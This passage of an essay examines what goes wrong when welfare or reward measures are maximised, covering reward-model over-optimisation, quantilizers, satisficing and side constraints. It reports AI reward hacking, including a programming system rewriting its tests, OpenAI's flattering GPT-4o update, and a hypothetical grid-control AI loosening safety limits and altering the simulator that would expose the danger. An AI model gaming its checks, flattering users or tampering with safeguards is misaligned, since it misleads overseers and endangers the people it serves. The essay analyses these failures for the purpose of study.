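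All these figures are worst-case bounds, and nobody has measured a loss of that size in a deployed system. The nearest thing to a measurement is a simulation in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities and simulated one comparison per person. It calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home, by comparing each group's result with the best single lottery for that group. With β at 4, the Nash method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.27, compared with a theoretical worst case of 2.07 for a whole population. It averaged 1.28 even when the simulated people made no mistakes, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee.

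Those losses are modest, but choosing the coffee at random gave 1.12. The Nash method raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues don't report a figure for standard RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the responses a chatbot might write.

### Optimising against a faulty reward

The losses described so far come from combining the preferences of people who want different things, and they would remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly fitted reward model. In practice, developers have limited data and have to guess the scores of answers that nobody has compared, so some scores are wrong. A language model trained to maximise the scores will then tend to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is over-optimisation, and it could happen even with only one user. Ten times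 as many comparisons would reduce over-optimisation, but would not reduce the loss in the 60/40 example when β is above 16.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known evidence. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could check the "true" score throughout. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data improved the results. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the judge was artificial, but it established this pattern of rise and fall.

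*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward in training.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
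| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's outputs, because the one misleading output is rare. Gans compares the starting model with the limit where the penalty goes to zero. Applying the formula for the trained model to his figures also shows what happens at intermediate penalties.

| Penalty λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average reward | Average quality |
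|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, which improves quality. Once output 2 is gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing output 1 with output 3, which adds the last 0.02 of reward but removes more than half of the quality. The developers see only the reward, which rises throughout, so they need some other check on quality to know when to stop. The example shows that quality can fall in this way even when the reward looks accurate. How common this is depends on the errors, especially the tails discussed earlier.

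*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, proposes a general explanation. A reward model compresses many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, into one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can get the same score. If the fake is easier to produce, training will favour it. The survey finds the same pattern in simple habits, such as writing long answers, and in more serious behaviour, such as a programming system rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass.

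The explanation fits many cases, but Wang and colleagues go too far when they call the problem inevitable. In Gans's example, moderate training improves quality a great deal. Wang and colleagues also treat the merging of different people's values as another form of compression, but people would still disagree even if the data were better.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Training can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. The fitted reward for flattery is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If λ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 55, so a model that flattered people half the time before training will do so 98% of the time afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when annotators' biases produce a reward for agreement,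 and finds in its experiments that such rewards are common and change the model's behaviour.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May the company said that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

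OpenAI said that before the release, its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

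The episode resembles over-optimisation because a measured score improved while the product got worse, but the reward may have predicted users' ratings correctly. If users sincerely give flattery a thumbs-up, the mistake was to treat momentary approval as a measure of how well the answer served them. In that case, collecting more ratings would only have measured the approval more precisely.

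## Ways to limit the damage, and their costs

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days, but a planner who has closed the wrong hospital may not be able to reopen it. She therefore has more reason to guard against bad choices in advance. She can change how she adds up welfare, search less hard for the highest score, rule out some options, or make most decisions without using totals.

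### Changing the sum

A prioritarian planner can add up a curved function of each person's welfare, u, such as −exp(−u/5), which rises steeply when u is low and flattens as u grows. Here is that function applied to the three-person table from the first section.

| Option | A | B | C | Total | Sum of −exp(−u/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | −1.10 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 | −1.16 |
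| Z | 20 | −1 | −2 | 17 | −2.73 |

X now wins. A's 20 contributes only −0.02 to Z's score, and no claim can raise it above zero, so A can't make Z win by exaggerating how good it would be. But A can still make Z win by claiming −20 under both X and Y, which lowers their scores to about −55. Any claim below about −3.5 would be enough. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate misery under this rule, rather than joy as under the plain sum.

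The same is true of honest mistakes. Z's score changes by only 0.03 if A's 20 should have been 15, but by 2.6 if C's −2 should have been −7. The planner also has to choose the constant in the formula, here 5, which determines how much priority the worse off get. With 20, Y wins, and with 200, Z wins.

Leximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. X wins again, because its lowest figure is 5, compared with 3 for Y and −2 for Z. Leximin needs no curve, and the planner only has to compare how well off people are, not the sizes of their gains and losses. But it would reject a gain of 10 units each for a thousand people if the worst-off person lost 0.01. A can also easily get Z chosen by reporting any figure below −2 for both X and Y.

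The Nash product multiplies people's welfare figures together. (It is different from the Nash training method in the previous section, though both are named after John Nash.) It is attractive because the ranking of options doesn't depend on the unit used for each person's welfare. If the planner multiplies B's figures by 10, every option's product is ten times as large and the ranking stays the same. But the product needs a zero point for each person, and it makes no sense when figures are negative. Z's product is 20 × (−1) × (−2) = 40, even though B and C are both miserable, because their two negative figures multiply to a positive. The planner could make all the figures positive by adding a constant, but the winner depends on the constant. X wins if she adds 3 to every figure, Y if she adds 10, and Z if she adds 1,000.

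Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, study a family of rules that includes the average, the Nash product and the minimum. The power mean of n positive utilities is

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

and a lower p gives more weight to the worse off. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, and its place is taken by the n-th root of the product. With 3 added to every figure in the table, the scores are as follows.

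| Power p | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 8 | 8.33 | 8.67 |
| ½ | 8 | 8.14 | 5.78 |
| 0 (Nash) | 8 | 7.96 | 3.58 |
| towards −∞ (the minimum) | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The choice of p also affects which voting rule is best. Armstrong and Mattei assume that voters' utilities are independent of each other and that no option is a favourite in advance. When many voters submit only rankings, the best rule gives options a fixed number of points for each place. Suppose there are three options and utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To maximise average utility, their formula gives 1, ½ and 0 points for first, second and third place, which is Borda's rule. To maximise the Nash product, it gives 1, ⅔ and 0, so avoiding last place matters more.

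Voters can gain by lying under these rules, but not if the planner instead draws the winner at random, with each option's chance proportional to its points. However, when Armstrong and Mattei simulated 100 voters and 20 options, the random rules produced much less welfare than the best fixed ones.

Harsanyi's theorem poses a more basic challenge to all these alternatives. Suppose everyone can have either 4 units for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing. If the units are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, everyone prefers the gamble because its expected value is 5. But on the curve above, the certain 4 scores −0.45 per person and the gamble averages −0.57, so the planner imposes the certain 4 against everybody's wishes, which violates the Pareto condition.

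She can avoid this by working out each person's expected utility before applying the curve. But then her own ranking of gambles violates the expected utility axioms, which Harsanyi insisted apply to social decisions as much as to individual ones. She can keep all his premises only if people are as cautious about risks to their own welfare as she is about inequality. Someone who already thinks that fairness can justify tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney may be willing to give up the axioms for social decisions.

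### Searching less hard

A planner can keep the plain sum and stop looking once she finds an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. Chappell notes in *Willpower Satisficing* that economists introduced it to save search costs, so it was a way of maximising once those costs are counted. A faulty measure is another reason to satisfice, because the options with the highest scores are often the ones the measure overrates most.

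Stopping early can help even if the planner doesn't stop at exactly the right time. In the earlier example, where she moved resources from companionship to health, welfare peaked at 5 units of each, but people were better off than at the start anywhere between 1 and 9 units of health. She still needed some sign other than the measure that she was getting close to 9.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a version of this idea with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system that has to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer. Its designer first chooses a trusted distribution, meaning a reasonably safe way of picking options at random, such as copying what experienced officials do. The quantilizer ranks those options by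 the measure and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1 it copies the officials, and as q approaches 0 it gets closer to argmax over the options they might choose.

Suppose that the highest-scoring of 1,000 options merely exploits the measure. Argmax always picks it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 options, so it picks the exploit 1% of the time.

A quantilizer picks no option more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the measure leaves out harms but no benefits, and the omitted harms average k under the trusted distribution, they therefore average at most k/q under the quantilizer. No other way of choosing among the trusted options has a better guarantee.

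For example, suppose the 1,000 options have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the exploit does 500 units of harm that the measure leaves out. Then k is 0.5.

| q | Average score | Average omitted harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | about 100 | 500 | −400 |

The best q in this example is 0.1. If the exploit did 50,000 units of harm instead, the planner would do best to copy the officials. She can't calculate the best q without knowing how bad the omitted harms are, and if she knew that, she might be able to fix the measure.

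The limit also applies to excellent policies. If the officials would choose an excellent policy only once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it at most 1% of the time, and if they would never choose it, neither will the quantilizer.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If one option in 20 is bad and the bad ones score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a bad one half the time. Repeated use adds to the risk. A planner who runs a 1% risk of picking an exploit in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of picking at least one.

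The guarantee weakens if the measure also omits benefits. Suppose half the trusted options have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The hidden effects average zero, so copying the officials seems safe. But if the harmful options score higher on the measure, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and does 10 units of hidden harm every time. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising, rather than anything in between.

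Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a misleading measure. For example, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its measure rewarded leaning forward. In all three tasks, systems that maximised the measure got a high score but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than copying human players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

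*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly a system optimises is unlikely to be worthwhile, because the system also becomes worse at planning and carrying out its ordinary work. It describes a narrower alternative, which is to train a system on whether an overseer approves of each step, with no credit for what happens later. The system then gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later score easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that this can stop language models from cheating over several steps. It doesn't prevent cheating that raises the score immediately, like the clickbait in the earlier example.

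### When good enough is worse than doing nothing

Satisficing is harder to defend as a theory of right and wrong. Suppose an act is permissible whenever it leads to a total of at least 15, and that Y, with a total of 16, will happen if the planner does nothing. The rule then permits her to step in and bring about X, with a total of 15, for no reason. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of satisficing permits something like this.

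In reply, Chappell keeps the requirement to maximise but limits how burdensome it can be. On this view, an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. Stepping in to replace Y with X is then wrong, because doing nothing is better and no harder. Bradley had already rejected attempts to rescue satisficing by counting personal sacrifice, but Chappell measures an act's burden by the willpower it takes instead of the welfare the agent loses. Suppose you set up a large donation while sleepwalking. Letting it go through costs you as much money as deciding to make it, but takes much less willpower, so it can more easily be morally required.

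This seems to answer Bradley, but it doesn't protect against a faulty measure, because the planner still picks the highest total she can reach without too much effort. Bradley's objection is weaker against a quantilizer, because it depends on the planner knowing that Y is better. A planner who quantilizes gives up a higher score partly because she distrusts the highest scores, though she will still sometimes pass over an option that really was better.

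Maximising and satisficing can also answer different questions. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues that their main insights don't conflict. The best act can be the one there is most reason to do, while a good-enough act is one that nobody deserves blame for choosing.

### How much information a safe objective needs

If searching too hard is dangerous, a more capable searcher should need a more accurate measure. Marklund and colleagues formalised this idea in March 2026. In their model, a designer gives an AI system a fixed measure of outcomes. The system learns exactly how the world works, then does whatever scores highest.

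Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two systems that have no information about what the designer wants. The first also has no information about the world and acts more or less at random. It is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot that falls over when switched on. The second has a perfect model of the world and maximises an arbitrary measure, which could mean rearranging everything people care about. The researchers assume that the second system does far worse, and call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values of the two systems' results.

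Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that the measure must contain if the system is to stay above this threshold. In bits, it is

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))].

Here V is the threshold, and ε is the average value of maximising an arbitrary measure plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the highest average chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the measure needs at least about 4 billion bits. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

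The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the system will be able to bring about. Identifying one good outcome is not much use if the system can't achieve it, so the designer has to prepare for a vast number of possibilities. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be much larger than the ones above, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

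The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this, since someone who wants clean water in one town probably wants it in the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal value within each group and no connection between groups. They argue that the number of bits would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for some kinds of similarity, but they leave more realistic ones to future work. The theorems also assume that the values people place on outcomes are unrelated to which outcomes the system can reach. The results therefore show how a capable maximiser could turn a small gap in its measure into a catastrophe, but they don't establish that real systems will.

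One example is a system that runs the software for an energy grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Its designers could forbid both actions once they had thought of them, but there might be too many other tricks to list.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Suppose a penalty keeps the system close to random behaviour, and the possible random behaviours differ in how good they really are. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some measure within that limit and some strength of penalty will lead to a better result than acting at random. The theorem doesn't give the right strength, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues concede that holding a system back also limits the good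 it can do, and they suggest letting it keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorems don't cover that case, because the theorems assume that the measure is fixed at the start.

### Ruling options out

People who think that no total could justify what Z does to B and C can leave the sum alone and restrict the options it applies to. Nozick called such restrictions side constraints. A side constraint forbids a kind of act even when one such act would prevent several more of the same kind. A judge who accepts a constraint against punishing the innocent may not frame one innocent man to stop a mob from killing five. If she wanted only to minimise wrongful deaths, she would frame him. Utilitarians and their critics often disagree about this (*Utilitarianism and its critics*), and *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) sides with the critics, arguing that the ends do not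 always justify the means.

Suppose the planner rules out any option that leaves someone below zero. This excludes Z, so Y wins with a total of 16. The rule lowers total welfare by one unit, and A can't get around it by exaggerating. But C, who prefers X to Y, can now get Y ruled out as well by claiming −1 under Y instead of 3. Cheating is harder if the constraint forbids specific acts, such as taking someone's house, because other people can check whether those acts have happened.

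A constraint also protects only what it covers. In the earlier example of health and companionship, the planner cut companionship to the legal minimum. If the law had guaranteed sleep instead, companionship would have had no protection.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued against constraints in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. He held that any system of rules that differs from utilitarianism must in some possible case require avoidable misery, and he suspected that following the rules even then could be superstitious "rule worship". Many defenders of constraints agree that they should give way if enough is at stake. That avoids the worst cases, but it means bad estimates can again cause harm. If saving a million lives justifies framing the innocent man, a planner who overestimates how many lives this would save will frame him when she shouldn't.

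### Keeping totals out of everyday decisions

A utilitarian can support firm rules without thinking they matter in themselves. R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. According to the profile *Richard Hare*, the intuitive level provides principles for daily life, such as not stealing. At the critical level, people work out which act or principle is best. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) discussed what to do when two duties seem to clash, which is when he thought critical thinking was needed.

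Suppose breaking a promise would raise total welfare by 10 units in 5% of cases and lower it by 10 in the other 95%. Someone who judges each case correctly 90% of the time, and breaks a promise whenever she thinks doing so will raise welfare, would rightly break 45 promises out of 1,000 and wrongly break 95. That would gain 450 units and lose 950. She would do better to keep every promise, unless her judgement were right more than 95% of the time. She would also find it harder to get others to cooperate if people stopped trusting her, which strengthens the case for keeping every promise.

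McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no ready-made rule. They would then have to use critical thinking very frequently. If so, Hare's view may still stop people from calculating whether to steal, but it protects them less than it seems to, because they are most likely to get the total wrong in hard cases.

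Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in 2022 to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. He argued that maximising anything means being willing to give up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have the right thing. Effective altruists disagree about what is good and often aren't sure themselves. Karnofsky thought they mostly avoided trouble because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, who didn't take maximising to its conclusion.

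This is good advice for someone who is unsure what to maximise, but it doesn't tell her how moderate to be. Holding back also leads to worse results when the measure is a good one. If a hospital has a scarce drug and knows each patient's chance of recovery, giving the drug to somebody it is less likely to help means fewer recoveries.

### The case for maximising anyway

A defender of maximising can say that most of these remedies treat a mistake in the objective as if it were a mistake in maximising. If the planner knows that her measure leaves out companionship, she should add it. If she knows that large estimates are unreliable, she should shrink them. If she thinks the worse off deserve priority, she should use a function that gives it to them. In each case, she should then choose the option that scores highest.

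In the quantilizer example with q = 0.1, the planner gets an average of 90. If she knows that the top-scoring option is the exploit, she can choose the next one down and get almost 100, so quantilizing is useful only if she can't tell which options are exploits.

Uncertainty can also make a maximiser moderate. Suppose the planner thinks that the correct weight on health is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, with the rest on companionship. If welfare depends on the logarithm of each good, as before, she maximises expected welfare by providing 5 units of each. Whichever weight is correct, welfare will be about 0.37 lower than if she had known it in advance. If she had planned for one weight and the other was correct, the loss would have been about 1.76. Her choice is much like what Karnofsky recommends, although she reaches it by maximising expected welfare.

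Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher (not the Armstrong of the voting paper), points out that going to an extreme can also be the best choice. He imagines a robot that can move between a left-hand square and a right-hand square. It gets a point for every turn it spends in the correct square, but never finds out which that is. If it thinks the left-hand square is 50.1% likely to be correct, the best plan is to go there and stay. Although the difference is tiny, moving back and forth would waste turns in between. Before anyone knew which square was more likely, somebody who cared only about the right-hand one would have agreed to stay in whichever turned out more likely.

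Armstrong then asks what would make this a bad plan. The robot might give the true goal too low a probability, or not have considered it at all. The true goal might be harder to achieve than its rivals, so that the robot neglects it in favour of easy points. Or each further turn in the same square might be worth a little less than the one before, in which case the robot should keep visiting both squares. Someone who expects maximising to go wrong probably believes something like this about human values.

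*The reverse Goodhart problem* takes this further. Suppose that maximising a measure U eventually reduces the true goal V. Consider a different goal, 2U − V. If U rises by 10 while V falls by 5, this other goal rises by 25, so anyone who held it would welcome the result. To predict that maximising U will backfire, we therefore need to know something about the goal, beyond the fact that U is only a proxy for it.

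Commenters objected that 2U − V is an artificial goal with the measure built into it. One argued that if a measure and a goal have only been correlated in the past, there is no particular reason to expect the correlation to hold in extreme conditions, which a powerful maximiser is likely to produce. This is a good reason to expect the link to weaken, but it doesn't by itself show that welfare will fall below its starting level, which also depends on what people value and what the maximiser takes away.

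Armstrong's more natural example is a utilitarian who does the best she can for the worst-off person. If the worst-off person's welfare keeps rising, so must the total, and the total may rise faster. But this too depends on the options. In the three-person table, X is best for the worst-off person but has the lowest total.

Most people think that several different goods matter, that these goods compete for resources, and that a great deal of one doesn't make up for having none of another. These beliefs imply that a backfire is likely. A planner who shares them can build them into her objective. But she can't include a good she hasn't thought of, so she may still want a trusted distribution, a firm rule or a reason to stop early.
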